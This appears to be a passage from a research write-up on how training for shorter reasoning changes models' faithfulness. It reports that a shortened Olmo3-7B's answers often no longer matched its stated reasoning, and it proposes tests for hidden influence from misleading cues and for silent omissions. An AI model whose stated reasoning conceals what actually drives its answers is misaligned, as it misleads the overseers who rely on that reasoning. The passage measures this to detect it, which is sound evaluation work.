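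One task was to predict diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo3-7B based its answer almost entirely on the glucose level and was 99.4% consistent. With L1 at a target of 1,000 tokens, consistency fell to 83.5% and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Glucose still appeared in the reasoning as the main factor, but the answers no longer reliably matched the reasoning. Consistency improved on other tasks. For example, Qwen3-8B's consistency in predicting breast cancer recurrence rose from 84.2% to between 90% and 95%.

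### Tests to run

- **Original model with enough room.** Raise the evaluation limit until very few of the original model's outputs reach it, then compare accuracy on easy and hard problems separately. Add a run of the original at the shortened model's average length.
- **Repeated answers.** Sample at least 16 answers per problem, and more on small benchmarks. Record the accuracy of single answers, the accuracy of the most common answer, and the share of answers that differ from it.
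- **Careful search.** Hide one error at a random place in many different texts. With 150 texts, a true drop from 94% to 84% would be statistically significant about 80% of the time.
- **Complete output.** Ask for a small change to a long file or document, and let a program check that every unchanged part is still there. Vary the position of the change, since omissions may occur only after the last edit.
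- **Hidden influence.** Ask questions with and without a misleading cue, and repeat the version without it to see how often answers switch by chance. Count separately whether the reasoning mentions the cue and whether it names the cue as a reason, and include answers that the cue did not change to measure false alarms.
- **Training control.** Run the same tests on a model that had equally many training steps without length pressure. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of shortening with that of the rest of the training.
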